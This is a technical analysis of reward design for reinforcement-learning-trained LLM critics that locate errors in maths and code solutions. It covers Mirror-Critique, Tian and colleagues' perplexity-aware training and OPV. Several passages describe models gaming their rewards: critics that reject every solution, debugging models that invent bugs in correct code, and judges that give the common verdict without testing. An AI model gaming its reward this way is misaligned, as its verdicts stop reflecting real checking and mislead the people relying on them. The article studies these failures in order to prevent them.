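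Bottman and Oblomkov cite similar results from three other teams. By their account, Zhan and colleagues' *PreciseCoder* (2026) finds that debugging models trained with unit tests as the only reward learn to invent bugs in correct code. Cheng and colleagues' *Euston* (2026) rewarded correct true-or-false verdicts to make a model less sycophantic, but the share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), Deng and colleagues found that a code judge rewarded only for its verdict favoured the more common verdict without testing the program.

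### What each remedy costs

Of the usual remedies, Mirror-Critique tried only resampling, which can waste data. About 25 of every 100 solutions in the uneven set were right. Discarding wrong solutions until the classes match leaves 50 solutions and throws away two-thirds of the wrong ones. Repeating the right solutions keeps all the data but gives the critic more chances to memorise them. Bottman and Oblomkov repeated correct functions about ten times each on average to match the number of buggy versions. Tian and colleagues leave the data unchanged and balance the classes in the loss function.

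An even split also trains the critic for a setting where half of all solutions are wrong. Suppose a critic trained this way judges 80% of each class correctly, and 90% of the solutions it judges in use are right. It will flag 26% of them, and 69% of those flags will be false alarms. A system that collects several critiques of each solution can correct for this by requiring more of them to agree before it reports an error, but this requires at least a rough estimate of how many solutions are wrong in use. If the critic has to name the erroneous step, exact match favours "no error" even with an even split.

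A false-alarm penalty keeps all the data. On Mirror-Critique's uneven set, a reward of −2 for rejecting a right solution would make both constant answers earn 0.25 on average:

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 0.25, \qquad 0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$$

The penalty would have worked with the team's Dr. GRPO advantages, though it cancels out under standard GRPO. But it gives each right solution three times the weight, so a mislabelled one does three times the damage. The critic also still learns to act as if half of all solutions were wrong, which brings back the mismatch when it is used. If the penalty is too large, the critic will approve too many solutions. Bottman and Oblomkov cite one example, Peng and colleagues' *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), which used such a penalty to stop a model from declaring every problem unsolvable.

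Early stopping needs no change to the data or the reward, but it doesn't remove the incentive to reject everything. Mirror-Critique's critic collapsed quickly, so stopping beforehand would have left it little time to learn. The average reward is a poor warning sign, because on Mirror-Critique's data it can rise towards 0.75 as the critic gets worse. Whoever trains the critic would have to track accuracy on right and wrong solutions separately, using a labelled test set with enough of both.

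Even then, it is hard to know when to stop training. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code runs at ratios of 0.95 and 1.25, the coder reported almost no bugs by step 20. The 0.95 run never recovered, while the 1.25 run reached 39% by step 100. In one logic-puzzle run, the share of correct verdicts on the class at risk fell to 6% at step 80 and recovered to 81% by step 120. Stopping at the low point would have made a temporary failure permanent. Neither team tested early stopping as a remedy.

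## Perplexity-aware training: separate credit for the verdict and the step

Mirror-Critique's critic learned to reject everything when three-quarters of its training solutions were wrong. Tian and colleagues trained critics on balanced data, but with plain GRPO the critics still rejected far too many error-free solutions. Their paper appeared in November 2025 and in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Their method rewards a critic separately for the verdict and the step, and makes two changes to how GRPO uses that reward.

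### The reward

Let c be 1 for a clean solution and 0 for an erroneous one, and let ĉ be the critic's verdict. Let s be the labelled step and ŝ the step that the critic names. The reward for the answer is

$$r_a = \begin{cases}0.8 & \text{if } c=\hat c=1\\ 0.6+F_1(\hat s,s) & \text{if } c=\hat c=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A critique in the required format earns another 0.1. The calculations below omit this bonus because it is normally the same for every critique.

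The F1 in this formula measures how far the named step overlaps with the true one. It is unrelated to the ProcessBench score of the same name. An F1 between two single step numbers can only be 0 or 1, so a right verdict with a wrong step would always earn 0.6. An F1 between the texts of two steps can take values in between:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{tokens in common}}{\text{tokens in } \hat s + \text{tokens in } s}$$

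The cosine solution from ProcessBench shows how much partial credit comparing texts would give. The table uses only the equation in each step and counts each number, "cos" and equals sign as one token. The true error is in step 2.

| Step named | Equation | Tokens shared with step 2 | Overlap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos 568 = cos 208 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 2 | cos 208 = cos −28 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
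| 3 | cos −28 = cos 28 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 4 | n = 28 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Step 1 is correct, but a critic that blamed it would still earn 88% of the full reward. The full steps also contain sentences, which would change the numbers. But adjacent lines of a calculation usually repeat most of each other's symbols, so comparing texts tends to reward a critic for blaming a step close to the erroneous one. That credit has little to do with whether the critic understood the mistake.

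Text overlap also creates a new lazy strategy if the critic may write out the text of the step. It could reject every solution and quote all of it as the faulty step. With L steps of equal length, the overlap would be 2/(L + 1), or 0.33 for five steps. A program can prevent this by accepting only a step number and looking up the step's text.

### What constant answers earn

On balanced data, a critic that accepts every solution gets an average reward of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A critic that flags every solution gets 0.5 × (0.6 + f), where f is its average overlap on the erroneous ones. Flagging everything therefore gets a higher reward than accepting everything when f exceeds 0.2.

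That is a low bar. In the earlier five-step example, step 1 holds the first error in 30% of erroneous solutions. Always naming step 1 would earn 0.45 even if the overlap were all or nothing, and probably more if the overlap compared texts. Under exact match on the same data, always answering "no error" earned 0.50 and always naming step 1 earned only 0.15, so the graded reward reverses their order.

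The reward has a similar effect on a critic that has read the solution but is unsure. Flagging has a higher expected reward when the chance of an error is above 0.8/(1.4 + f). The table compares this threshold with the one under exact match for a critic that suspects several steps equally. It assumes an overlap of 1 for the right step and 0 for the others.

| Steps under suspicion | Flag under exact match if error chance exceeds | Flag under graded reward if error chance exceeds |
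|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |

The threshold rises much less under the graded reward, so this reward encourages fewer missed errors in long solutions. But it also encourages some false alarms, because a critic with one suspect step would get the highest expected reward by flagging it even when the solution is twice as likely to be error-free as to contain an error.

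### What GRPO keeps of the reward

These payoffs show the incentives of a critic that maximises its average reward over all solutions. Under GRPO, most of the difference between the reward of 0.8 for a clean solution and up to 1.6 for an erroneous one cancels, as class weights do. If Tian's team had changed the 0.8 to 0.1, the clean groups would have produced the same updates.

The credit for a right verdict with a wrong step still affects the advantages because it adds a third reward value to the group. Tian and colleagues sampled five critiques of each solution. Suppose two critiques accept an erroneous solution, two reject it but name the wrong step, and one names the right step. The table gives the advantage of each critique.

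| Reward | Accepts | Rejects, wrong step | Rejects, right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | −0.50 | −0.50 | +2.00 |
| Verdict only | −1.22 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Graded, overlap 0 for the wrong step | −0.96 | +0.07 | +1.78 |
| Graded, overlap 0.8 for the wrong step | −1.22 | +0.72 | +1.00 |

With no text overlap, the graded reward discourages acceptance about twice as strongly as exact match and keeps most of the incentive to find the right step. At an overlap of 0.8, which the neighbours of the faulty cosine step have, it behaves much more like a verdict reward. Comparing step numbers would therefore give the critic a stronger incentive to locate the error than comparing texts.

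Partial credit also changes the neutral class mix. Under exact match, a critic that answers only "no error" or "step 1" gets no training signal from a solution whose error is at step 3, because both answers score 0. Under the graded reward, "step 1" scores at least 0.6 there, and GRPO turns the difference into a full-sized update towards flagging. Every erroneous solution then pushes this critic towards "step 1" as hard as every clean one pushes it towards "no error". This makes the neutral mix an even split, as under the verdict reward, rather than the 23% clean under exact match.

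Separate credit also makes groups with no training signal rarer. If a critic has a 5% chance of naming the exact step, all five critiques in a group fail 77% of the time, and exact match then gives no signal. If the same critic rejects erroneous solutions half the time, all five accept only 3% of the time. But rewarding text overlap can add noise. Suppose all five critiques reject the solution but none finds the error, and four have an overlap of 0.30 while the fifth has 0.25. GRPO gives the four an advantage of +0.5 and the fifth −2.0, though the difference may come from a few shared symbols.

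### The reason given for the graded reward

Tian and colleagues designed the graded reward to counter the bias towards "correct" verdicts that they see in a 0-or-1 reward, and to encourage finding the first error. They chose the base rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 by experiment, within what they call a typical range, and intend the reward's size to match the task's difficulty.

The arithmetic of exact match implies the same pull, but DeepCritic's results did not show it, possibly because its data contained few clean solutions. GRPO also removes part of the intended match between reward and difficulty, because its updates depend on the size of the 0.6 relative to the step credit but not on the size of the 0.8.

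The reported ablations do not test the claim because none of them replaces the graded reward with a reward of 0 or 1. They remove the perplexity weighting, the class averaging, or both, and the version without either is the paper's plain GRPO baseline. Running plain GRPO on the same data with an exact-match reward would have shown whether the graded reward prevents over-acceptance and whether it causes more false alarms.

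### Familiar text and the perplexity bias

The paper's main explanation for poor critiques concerns how familiar the wording of a solution is to the critic. The usual measure is perplexity. For a solution of T tokens y₁ to y_T, written in response to a problem x, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives each token, given everything before it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. A lower perplexity means the text is closer to what the model would have written.

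Tian and colleagues built a benchmark called OPS, for One-to-many Problem-Solution, to separate the wording from the problem. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 each wrote solutions to problems from the MATH test set. Each model's solutions form one subset, and the three subsets contain the same problems and final answers but different reasoning. The same three models then served as critics. The table gives the percentage of erroneous solutions each critic accepted before any training.

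| Critic | Written by Llama | Written by Mistral | Written by Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 72.4 |
| Llama | 44.8 | 21.9 | 43.2 |
| Mistral | 87.9 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

Qwen2 missed more than twice as many errors in its own solutions as in Mistral's. It also raised false alarms on only 6.3% of its own error-free solutions, compared with 30.8% of Mistral's. Neither of the other two critics clearly favored its own solutions. Llama treated its own solutions and Qwen2's about the same, and Mistral accepted nearly every solution.

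The paper's statistical analysis finds that models tend to judge low-perplexity solutions as correct, which Tian and colleagues call an imbalanced evaluation preference. Some of this tendency may be reasonable, because a false step can also have high perplexity for a model that knows the subject. It becomes harmful when the critic accepts a familiar kind of mistake or rejects a sound argument written in an unusual style.

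### From missed errors to false alarms

Reinforcement learning shifted Qwen2's mistakes from mostly missed errors to mostly false alarms. On solutions written by Llama, plain GRPO reduced its missed errors from 51.8% to 7.9% but raised its false alarms from 17.1% to 39.1%. Overall accuracy still rose from 65.6% to 76.5%.

The paper measures this leaning with a balance indicator:

$$\text{BI} = \text{missed-error rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}$$

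A positive value means the critic accepts too readily, and a negative one means it rejects too readily. In the example above, the indicator went from +34.6 to −31.1. The next table averages the indicator's absolute value over the three OPS subsets, so lower is better. Accuracy measures only whether the verdict is correct. The supervised models learned from GPT-4o's step-by-step annotations.

| Method | Qwen2: imbalance | Qwen2: accuracy | Llama: imbalance | Llama: accuracy | Mistral: imbalance | Mistral: accuracy |
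|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.4 | 64.7 | 21.7 | 64.1 | 84.7 | 52.4 |
| Supervised | 17.8 | 69.0 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 13.7 | 68.3 |
| GRPO | 35.2 | 74.8 | 36.6 | 75.6 | 32.7 | 68.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 29.6 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 76.7 | 40.6 | 66.9 |
| Full method | 17.1 | 79.8 | 16.8 | 77.9 | 24.7 | 68.8 |

Without the sign, the untrained Qwen2 and its GRPO version look equally unbalanced, though one accepts too much and the other rejects too much. The indicator also needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a critic that judged by coin toss would have an average imbalance near 0.

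Overcorrection of initial leniency does not fully explain the swing, because Llama started out nearly balanced. Averaged over the subsets, the untrained Llama missed 36.6% of errors and raised false alarms on 35.2% of clean solutions. After GRPO, it missed 6.1% and raised false alarms on 42.8%. Mistral, which had accepted nearly everything before training, ended up missing 15.2% of errors and raising false alarms on 47.9% of clean solutions.

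Two things suggest that the larger payoff for erroneous solutions does not cause the false alarms. GRPO cancels most of the payoff gap, and on balanced data the remaining partial credit gives constant answers no advantage either way. Dr. GRPO keeps the gap because it does not divide by the standard deviation, so it should have produced more false alarms than GRPO if the gap were responsible. Assuming its runs used the same reward as the plain GRPO runs, the results fit this prediction only for Mistral. The average false alarm rate for Qwen2 was 37.7% with Dr. GRPO and 42.9% with GRPO, and for Llama it was 39.3% and 42.8%. Dr. GRPO also treats critique length differently, so this comparison doesn't settle the cause.

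### Weighting by perplexity

Tian and colleagues use perplexity to adjust the advantages, so that training favours verdicts that go against the critic's preference. Rejecting a familiar erroneous solution and accepting an unfamiliar error-free one should both receive more reinforcement.

A simple rule, invented here for illustration, shows how such a weight works. Let z be the solution's log-perplexity relative to the batch, in standard deviations, so that familiar solutions have negative values. Let v be +1 if the critique accepts and −1 if it rejects. Positive advantages become

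$$\tilde A_i = A_i\,e^{\beta v_i z}$$

and negative ones stay as they are. Take a familiar erroneous solution with z = −1 and β = 0.4. If one of five critiques names the right step and the other four accept the solution, the successful critique has an advantage of +2.00. The weight raises it to +2.98, while the four failures stay at −0.50. If the same solution had been unfamiliar, with z = +1, the weight would have lowered the successful critique to +1.34, because rejecting unfamiliar text needs no encouragement.

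The weight has to be applied after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Only critiques with the right verdict get more than the format bonus, and within a group these all give the same verdict on the same text, so they share the same weight. Applying that weight before the division would rescale the whole group's rewards, and the division would cancel it, as it does a class weight.

The team also tracked the critic's verdicts during training on solutions of low, medium and high perplexity. Plain GRPO seldom sampled critiques that accepted high-perplexity solutions or rejected low-perplexity ones. With the weighting, the verdict rates for the three groups moved closer together. This shows that the method changed which verdicts the critic tried, but not that the new verdicts were right, because some of the original difference between the groups may have reflected real differences in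 solution quality.

In the OPS results, the Qwen2 critic's false-alarm rate before training was 24 points higher on Mistral's clean solutions than on its own. The gap was still 20 points after plain GRPO, but 9 after the full method. With Llama as the critic, however, the gap between Mistral's solutions and Qwen2's was 8 points after plain GRPO and 10 after the full method.

The extra false alarms on Mistral's solutions may also have causes other than familiarity. Mistral, trained with plain GRPO, rejected 53.7% of its own clean solutions, a higher share than it rejected from either of the other models. Mistral's reasoning may be harder to follow. If the labels are based on final answers, some of its "clean" solutions may also contain wrong steps that a critic should flag.

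### Averaging the loss within each class

The other remedy is the class-averaged loss mentioned earlier, which leaves out terms equal to zero. With ℓ for each remaining loss term, C and E for the terms from clean and erroneous solutions, and n for the number of terms in each, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i\in C}\ell_i+\frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i\right)$$

This is useful even when the data is balanced, because the graded reward produces more non-zero terms from erroneous solutions than from clean ones. Suppose a critic gives the right verdict 90% of the time on both classes. On a clean solution, all five critiques earn the same reward 59% of the time, which makes every advantage zero, so only 41% of clean groups contribute. An erroneous solution can still contribute when all five critiques reject it, because they may name different steps and earn different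 overlaps. If the overlaps nearly always differ, almost every erroneous group contributes.

Only groups with mixed verdicts change how readily the critic rejects solutions, and these make up 41% of both classes. Under an ordinary average, clean and erroneous solutions would push the critic about equally hard. Class averaging divides the clean solutions' push by fewer terms, which makes it about 2.4 times as strong as the push from erroneous solutions. In this example, that moves the critic towards acceptance, the correction these over-rejecting critics needed.

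It could harm a critic that already accepted too much by pushing it to accept even more, if that critic's clean groups again had fewer non-zero terms.

### The ablation

Tian and colleagues removed each remedy in turn for Qwen2. The table gives percentages averaged over the three OPS subsets.

| Version | Missed errors | False alarms | Imbalance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 7.6 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
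| Perplexity weighting only | 9.4 | 33.5 | 24.1 | 78.5 |
| Both remedies | 11.6 | 28.8 | 17.1 | 79.8 |

Perplexity weighting alone accounts for 3.8 of the 5.0 points of improvement in accuracy and 11 of the 18 points in balance. Adding class averaging makes the critic still more likely to accept a solution, so it raises fewer false alarms and misses slightly more errors, as expected from the example above. Class averaging raised accuracy by more than three points on the solutions by Mistral and by Qwen2, but lowered it by about three on those by Llama.

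With class averaging alone, the critic was better balanced than under the full method but noticeably less accurate, though still more accurate than with plain GRPO. The team concludes that balancing false alarms and missed errors is not enough to make a good critic. Changing how readily the critic rejects text overall trades one kind of mistake for the other, while judging familiar and unfamiliar text by the same standard can reduce the total.

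The sum was 50.5 percentage points with plain GRPO and 40.4 with the full method. The final critic still reported errors in more than a quarter of error-free solutions, and its indicator was negative on all three subsets. The perplexity weighting succeeded most clearly with the model that had shown the strongest preference for its own text, but no ablation covers the other two models.

Mistral's gains are too small to interpret. The published percentages are consistent with 315 clean and 315 erroneous solutions per subset. At that size, its 0.4-point improvement over plain GRPO amounts to about eight verdicts out of 1,890.

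### Results on ProcessBench

OPS accuracy leaves out the step, so ProcessBench provides the test of localization. These are average F1 scores over its four subsets.

| Method | Qwen2 | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| Supervised | 24.6 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
| GRPO | 38.0 | 38.9 | 27.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 40.2 | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| Full method | 42.2 | 42.6 | 28.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning with the graded reward. For Qwen2, plain GRPO adds 11.4 points and the two remedies add another 4.3. Dr. GRPO, which needs no perplexity calculation, achieves more than half of those 4.3 points. The full method has the best score in 11 of the paper's 15 comparisons (three models, each on four subsets and the average).

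The supervised Qwen2 critic shows that verdicts can improve while localization gets worse. Its accuracy on OPS was 4.3 points higher than the untrained model's, but its ProcessBench score was 1.9 points lower. Tian and colleagues suggest that accurate step labels are hard to obtain in large numbers. The reinforcement learning runs did not include a variant with only a verdict reward, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from the separate credit for the step.

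According to the paper, plain GRPO and Dr. GRPO overfit their training data, which came from MATH, and the full method generalises better. The scores partly support this. With Llama, plain GRPO scored higher than the full method on the MATH subset (43.4 against 41.3) but lower on OlympiadBench (25.3 against 34.0). However, the same GRPO critic scored 57.9 on GSM8K, which is also outside its training data, so its weakness on olympiad problems may reflect their difficulty as well as overfitting.

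All these scores are probably somewhat too high. The team trained each reinforcement learning critic for 400 steps, saved a version every 50, and reported the one with the best average over OPS and ProcessBench. Choosing a version by its test scores favours those that scored well by chance. The team selected the baselines the same way, so this affects the comparison between methods less than the absolute scores, but a lead of one or two points could depend on chance differences between versions.

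The absolute score is low compared with DeepCritic's ProcessBench average of 66.3, but DeepCritic started from a newer model and had already reached 52.4 before reinforcement learning. The difference between the two projects is therefore weak evidence about whether exact match or graded credit is the better reward.

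## OPV: credit that shrinks with distance from the true step

Tian and colleagues gave partial credit for naming a step whose text overlaps with the erroneous one. *OPV*, a December 2025 paper led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead gives less credit the further the named step's number is from the erroneous step's. OPV, short for Outcome-based Process Verifier, is a critic with 32 billion parameters. The team trained it on tens of thousands of expert-labelled solutions, collected over several rounds in which they used the critic to help choose what the experts should read.

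### Collecting the labels

The solutions come from reasoning models, which often try several approaches and correct themselves before settling on an answer. This makes the text slow to read and hard to divide into steps, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3, condenses each solution, leaving out failed attempts and repeated calculations. The condensed solutions in the team's test set average about seven steps. The team first tried the summaries that reasoning models write themselves, but these omitted crucial steps.

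The critic sees only the rewritten solution, so a bad summary can cause a wrong judgement. The team ran the finished critic on a public dataset of model-written solutions, this time using the models' own summaries to save money. Experts checked 50 of the solutions it had flagged and found that six were correct. In two of those six, the summary had a gap that the full reasoning did not.

To choose solutions for labelling, the current critic judges each one N times. Its consistency is the share of judgements that give the most common index:

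$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[\hat\ell_j=\ell]$$

About 80% of the solutions sent to the experts had low consistency, with a cut-off of 0.25 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. The rest were chosen at random from solutions with high consistency, in case the critic was confidently wrong. Suppose the critic judges a solution eight times, finding no error three times, an error at step 2 three times and an error at step 3 twice. The consistency is 3/8, which counts as low only in the second round.

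This measure rates a critic whose answers vary between steps 2 and 3 as no more certain than one whose answers vary between "no error" and step 6. The selection therefore probably favours solutions whose error is hard to locate exactly.

Three experts read each selected solution alongside a reference solution. The team kept the label if all three found no error, or if at least two found an error within the same two-step window. The experts ignored a flaw before the first definite error if two or three sentences could repair it.

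The critic and other strong models then wrote critiques of the labelled solutions, and the team fine-tuned the critic on the critiques that named the labelled step. The team used the new critic to choose the next batch of solutions for the experts to label. This process produced more than 40,000 labelled solutions, including 2,200 held back as a test set called OPV-Bench.

The last training stage was reinforcement learning with DAPO, which ran for 80 steps with eight critiques per solution. Before this stage, the team removed solutions so ambiguous that even experts struggled with them, since their labels might be wrong. They also removed solutions with obvious errors, which could have taught the critic to look only for simple patterns. The paper gives no numerical threshold for either filter.

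### The reward

With c and ĉ for the true verdict and the critic's verdict, and s and ŝ for the labelled step and the named one, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } \hat c \neq c\\ \lambda^{|\hat s - s|} & \text{if } \hat c = c\end{cases}$$

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. A correct "no error" earns 1, since both indices are −1 and the distance is zero. The paper does not state the value of λ, so the examples here use 0.5 and 0.2. For a six-step solution whose first error is at step 3, the rewards are:

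| Answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Step 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Step 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Step 6 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| "No error" | −1 | −1 |

If the solution were clean, "no error" would earn 1 and every step would earn −1.

OPV numbers steps from 0 and uses −1 for "no error", so "no error" is only one away from the first step. A reward based on distance alone would therefore give λ to a critic that approved a solution with a wrong first step. The separate rule for wrong verdicts prevents this.

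The −1 is less severe than it looks. DAPO keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so adding 1 to every reward and then halving it changes nothing. A wrong verdict then earns 0, the exact step earns 1, and a right verdict with a step d places off earns

$$\frac{1+\lambda^{d}}{2}$$

A critic that rejects an erroneous solution but blames a step at the opposite end from the true error still gets about half of the full reward. On the same scale, Tian and colleagues' reward is at least 0.375 for a correct verdict with the wrong step.

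The next table shows the advantages in a group of eight critiques of the same six-step solution. Three answer "no error", two name step 6, two name step 4 and one names step 3, the true error.

| Reward | "No error" | Step 6 | Step 4 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Verdict only | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| OPV, λ = 0.2 | −1.17 | +0.30 | +0.58 | +1.75 |
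| OPV, λ = 0.5 | −1.21 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +1.46 |

OPV's reward discourages missed errors almost as strongly as a verdict reward does, and it still favours the exact step. It also reinforces the two critiques that name step 6, three steps from the true one, because the "no error" answers bring the group's average reward below zero.

### The case for paying near misses

The team chose this reward because the exact erroneous step is so hard to find in difficult solutions that critiques rarely receive any reward under exact match. Rewarding a correct verdict on the solution already solves most of this problem. Distance-based credit matters more once the critic reliably rejects flawed solutions but cannot yet locate the error.

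Suppose every critique rejects the solution, and each has a 5% chance of naming the exact step, a 40% chance of being one step off, a 30% chance of being two off and a 25% chance of being three off. Under exact match, 66% of groups of eight would provide no training signal because all eight critiques would receive the same reward. A fixed bonus for the correct verdict would not help, because all eight would receive it. With distance credit, a group provides no signal only if all eight critiques are equally far off, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

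The reward in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* has the weakness of the flat bonus. If all the critiques of a failed run give the right verdict but none catches a real mistake, they all earn the same 0.3.

The extra signal helps only if it favors better critiques. When no critique in a group finds the error, and half the answers are one step off and half are two steps off, the nearer half gets an advantage of +1 whatever the value of λ. Those nearer answers may come from a better understanding of the solution or from a lucky guess. In the cosine solution, a critic that blames step 3 would earn λ even though step 3 is a true statement.

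The other argument for distance credit is that the boundaries between steps are partly arbitrary. DeepSeek-V3 sets them, and another summary might put the same mistake one step later. The experts' two-step window exists because some errors spread over more than one step. For 23% of the erroneous school-level solutions in OPV-Bench, and 15% of those from high-school competitions, only two of the three experts agreed. An exact-match reward would give no credit for a neighbouring step that one of the experts might have chosen.

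However, the team removed the most ambiguous solutions before reinforcement learning, which leaves fewer cases where this matters. The ambiguity can also be between steps that are several paragraphs apart. In one of the paper's case studies, a solution that minimises an expression in a, b and c assumes early on that a = b, because the expression is symmetric. Four paragraphs later it claims, without proof, that every other case gives a larger value. The critic blames the assumption, but a marker could accept it as provisional and blame the unproved claim. With λ at 0.5, a critic that disagreed with the label would earn only 0.06 for the step.

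A trainer who has the three experts' separate answers could instead give full reward for any step that at least one of them identified as the error. That would allow for disagreement among the experts without rewarding steps that none of them considered wrong.

### Hedging between candidate steps

Distance credit can also change which step an unsure critic should name. Suppose a critic knows that a solution contains an error and assigns a probability of 0.4 to step 1, 0.3 to step 4 and 0.3 to step 5. Under exact match, it should name step 1. With distance credit, the expected rewards are:

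| Step named | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.403 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.363 |
| 5 | 0.475 | 0.361 |

With λ at 0.5, step 4 becomes the best answer because it earns something if the error is at step 5. The switch occurs at λ = 1/3, where the difference between naming step 4 and naming step 1 changes sign:

$$(0.3+0.3\lambda+0.4\lambda^3)-(0.4+0.3\lambda^3+0.3\lambda^4) = (0.3\lambda-0.1)(1-\lambda^3)$$

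This hedge lowers the chance of naming the exact step from 40% to 30%, but raises the chance of being within one step from 40% to 60%. A person who reads around the flagged step may prefer the hedge. But if the error was at step 1, a program that cuts the solution just before the flagged step would keep the error, and the solver would continue from it.

Exponential decay does have one useful property, which is that it never makes a critic name a step it considers impossible. Let a and b be two neighbouring candidates, with only impossible steps between them. For any step k from a to b, the expected credit has the form

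$$E(k) = A\lambda^{k-a}+B\lambda^{b-k}$$

where A collects the credit from a and any earlier candidates, and B does the same for b and any later ones. Both terms are convex in k, which means that the curve sags between its ends, so the highest value is always at a or b. Outside the range of the candidates, the credit only falls. For example, if steps 2 and 4 are equally likely, naming either one earns (1 + λ²)/2, while naming step 3 earns λ. The first is larger by (1 − λ)²/2.

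### What constant answers earn

Let c now stand for the share of clean solutions, and let m be the average distance credit that a fixed step earns on erroneous ones. Always answering "no error" earns c − (1 − c), and always naming that step earns −c + (1 − c)m. The two are equal when

$$2c-1 = -c+(1-c)m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=\frac{1+m}{3+m}$$

This share must lie between 33% and 50%. In the earlier five-step example, where the first error is most often at step 1, always naming step 1 gives m = 0.49 when λ is 0.5. Always naming step 2 gives 0.54, because step 2 has neighbours on both sides. The best fixed answer is then no longer the most common label, and the break-even share is 43%. When λ is 0.2, step 1 is again the better choice, and the break-even share is 40%. The break-even share was 23% with exact match and 50% with the verdict reward.

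These shares come from comparing average rewards, so they apply to methods that keep the scale of the rewards, such as Dr. GRPO. Under DAPO, the neutral mix is an even split, for the same reason as with Tian and colleagues' graded reward. The paper does not report the class mix of its reinforcement learning data.

The same algebra gives the threshold for a critic that has read the solution and maximises its average reward. If its best step would earn an average credit of f when there is an error, flagging pays when

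$$P(\text{error}) > \frac{2}{3+f}$$

With one suspect step, the threshold is 50%. With three equally likely adjacent steps and λ at 0.5, the critic names the middle step, f is 0.67, and the threshold is 55%, compared with 75% under exact match. The earlier critic that was 70% sure of an error but answered "no error" under exact match would now flag step 2, because that would earn 0.18 on average, while "no error" would earn −0.40.

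In the earlier exact-match example, DAPO's removal of silent groups favoured clean solutions, but with distance credit it can favour erroneous ones. If the critic gives the right verdict 90% of the time on both classes, an evenly split dataset would produce batches that are 36% clean. However, the critic would learn only about where the error is from many of the additional erroneous groups.

### Results on OPV-Bench

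The team compared the finished critic with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model from which it started. Each critic judged every solution eight times, and the most common answer counted. These are the F1 scores when the critics had no reference answer:

| Standard for an erroneous solution | Starting model | OPV |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Within one step | 72.9 | 79.1 |
| Verdict only | 75.5 | 83.1 |

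The gain is twice as large for the verdict as for the exact step. Getting within one step of the error is also easier to do by luck than naming the exact step. If the error is equally likely to be at any of seven steps, a critic that always names the fourth is exactly right 14% of the time and within one step 43% of the time.

These scores use OPV's F1, which combines precision and recall for clean solutions and counts a flag on the wrong step as approval of the solution. ProcessBench's F1 is instead the harmonic mean of the accuracies on erroneous and clean solutions. About 51% of OPV-Bench is clean, so a critic that always answered "no error" would have 100% recall, 51% precision and an F1 of 67.5, whereas ProcessBench's formula would give it 0. Without reference answers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores 64.7 and gpt-oss-120b 64.1 when the flag must be on the exact step, both lower than that critic's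 67.5.

The percentages below, again without reference answers, show accuracy by class. They are calculated from the paper's results for the three difficulty levels and may be off by a few tenths because of rounding. Those results also include the last fine-tuned version of the critic without reinforcement learning.

| Critic | Clean solutions approved | Erroneous solutions flagged | Located within one step | Located exactly |
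|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.6 | 45.3 | 36.5 | 29.8 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 75.4 | 85.1 | 73.5 | 62.3 |
| Finished OPV | 81.3 | 85.2 | 75.1 | 62.5 |

The starting model approved most of the erroneous solutions. The finished critic identifies the exact erroneous step more than twice as often, but this improvement is not apparent from the paper's F1 scores of 71.1 against 74.7. ProcessBench's formula, applied to all of OPV-Bench at once, would give about 45 for the starting model, 68 for the fine-tuned version and 71 for the finished critic.

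Nearly all the improvement in locating errors came from fine-tuning on the expert labels. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced false alarms, from about 25% to 19% of clean solutions. The share of errors located exactly barely changed, while the share located within one step rose by 1.6 points, or about 18 of 1,080 solutions. Hedging would produce more near misses without more exact hits, but a difference this small could be chance.

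When the critics had a reference answer, reinforcement learning raised the share of errors they located exactly from 77.0% to 79.4% and the share of clean solutions they approved from 75.9% to 78.6%.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of distance credit, because the paper has no run with a different reward. A plain verdict reward might have reduced false alarms just as much, and exact match might have improved location more. The larger comparison with the starting model is even less informative about the reward, because it also includes the effects of the new labels and all the fine-tuning.

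### Results on ProcessBench

On ProcessBench, the gains are much more even across the three standards. These scores use the paper's F1, without reference answers:

| Standard for an erroneous solution | Starting model | OPV | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 73.6 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| Within one step | 80.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 |
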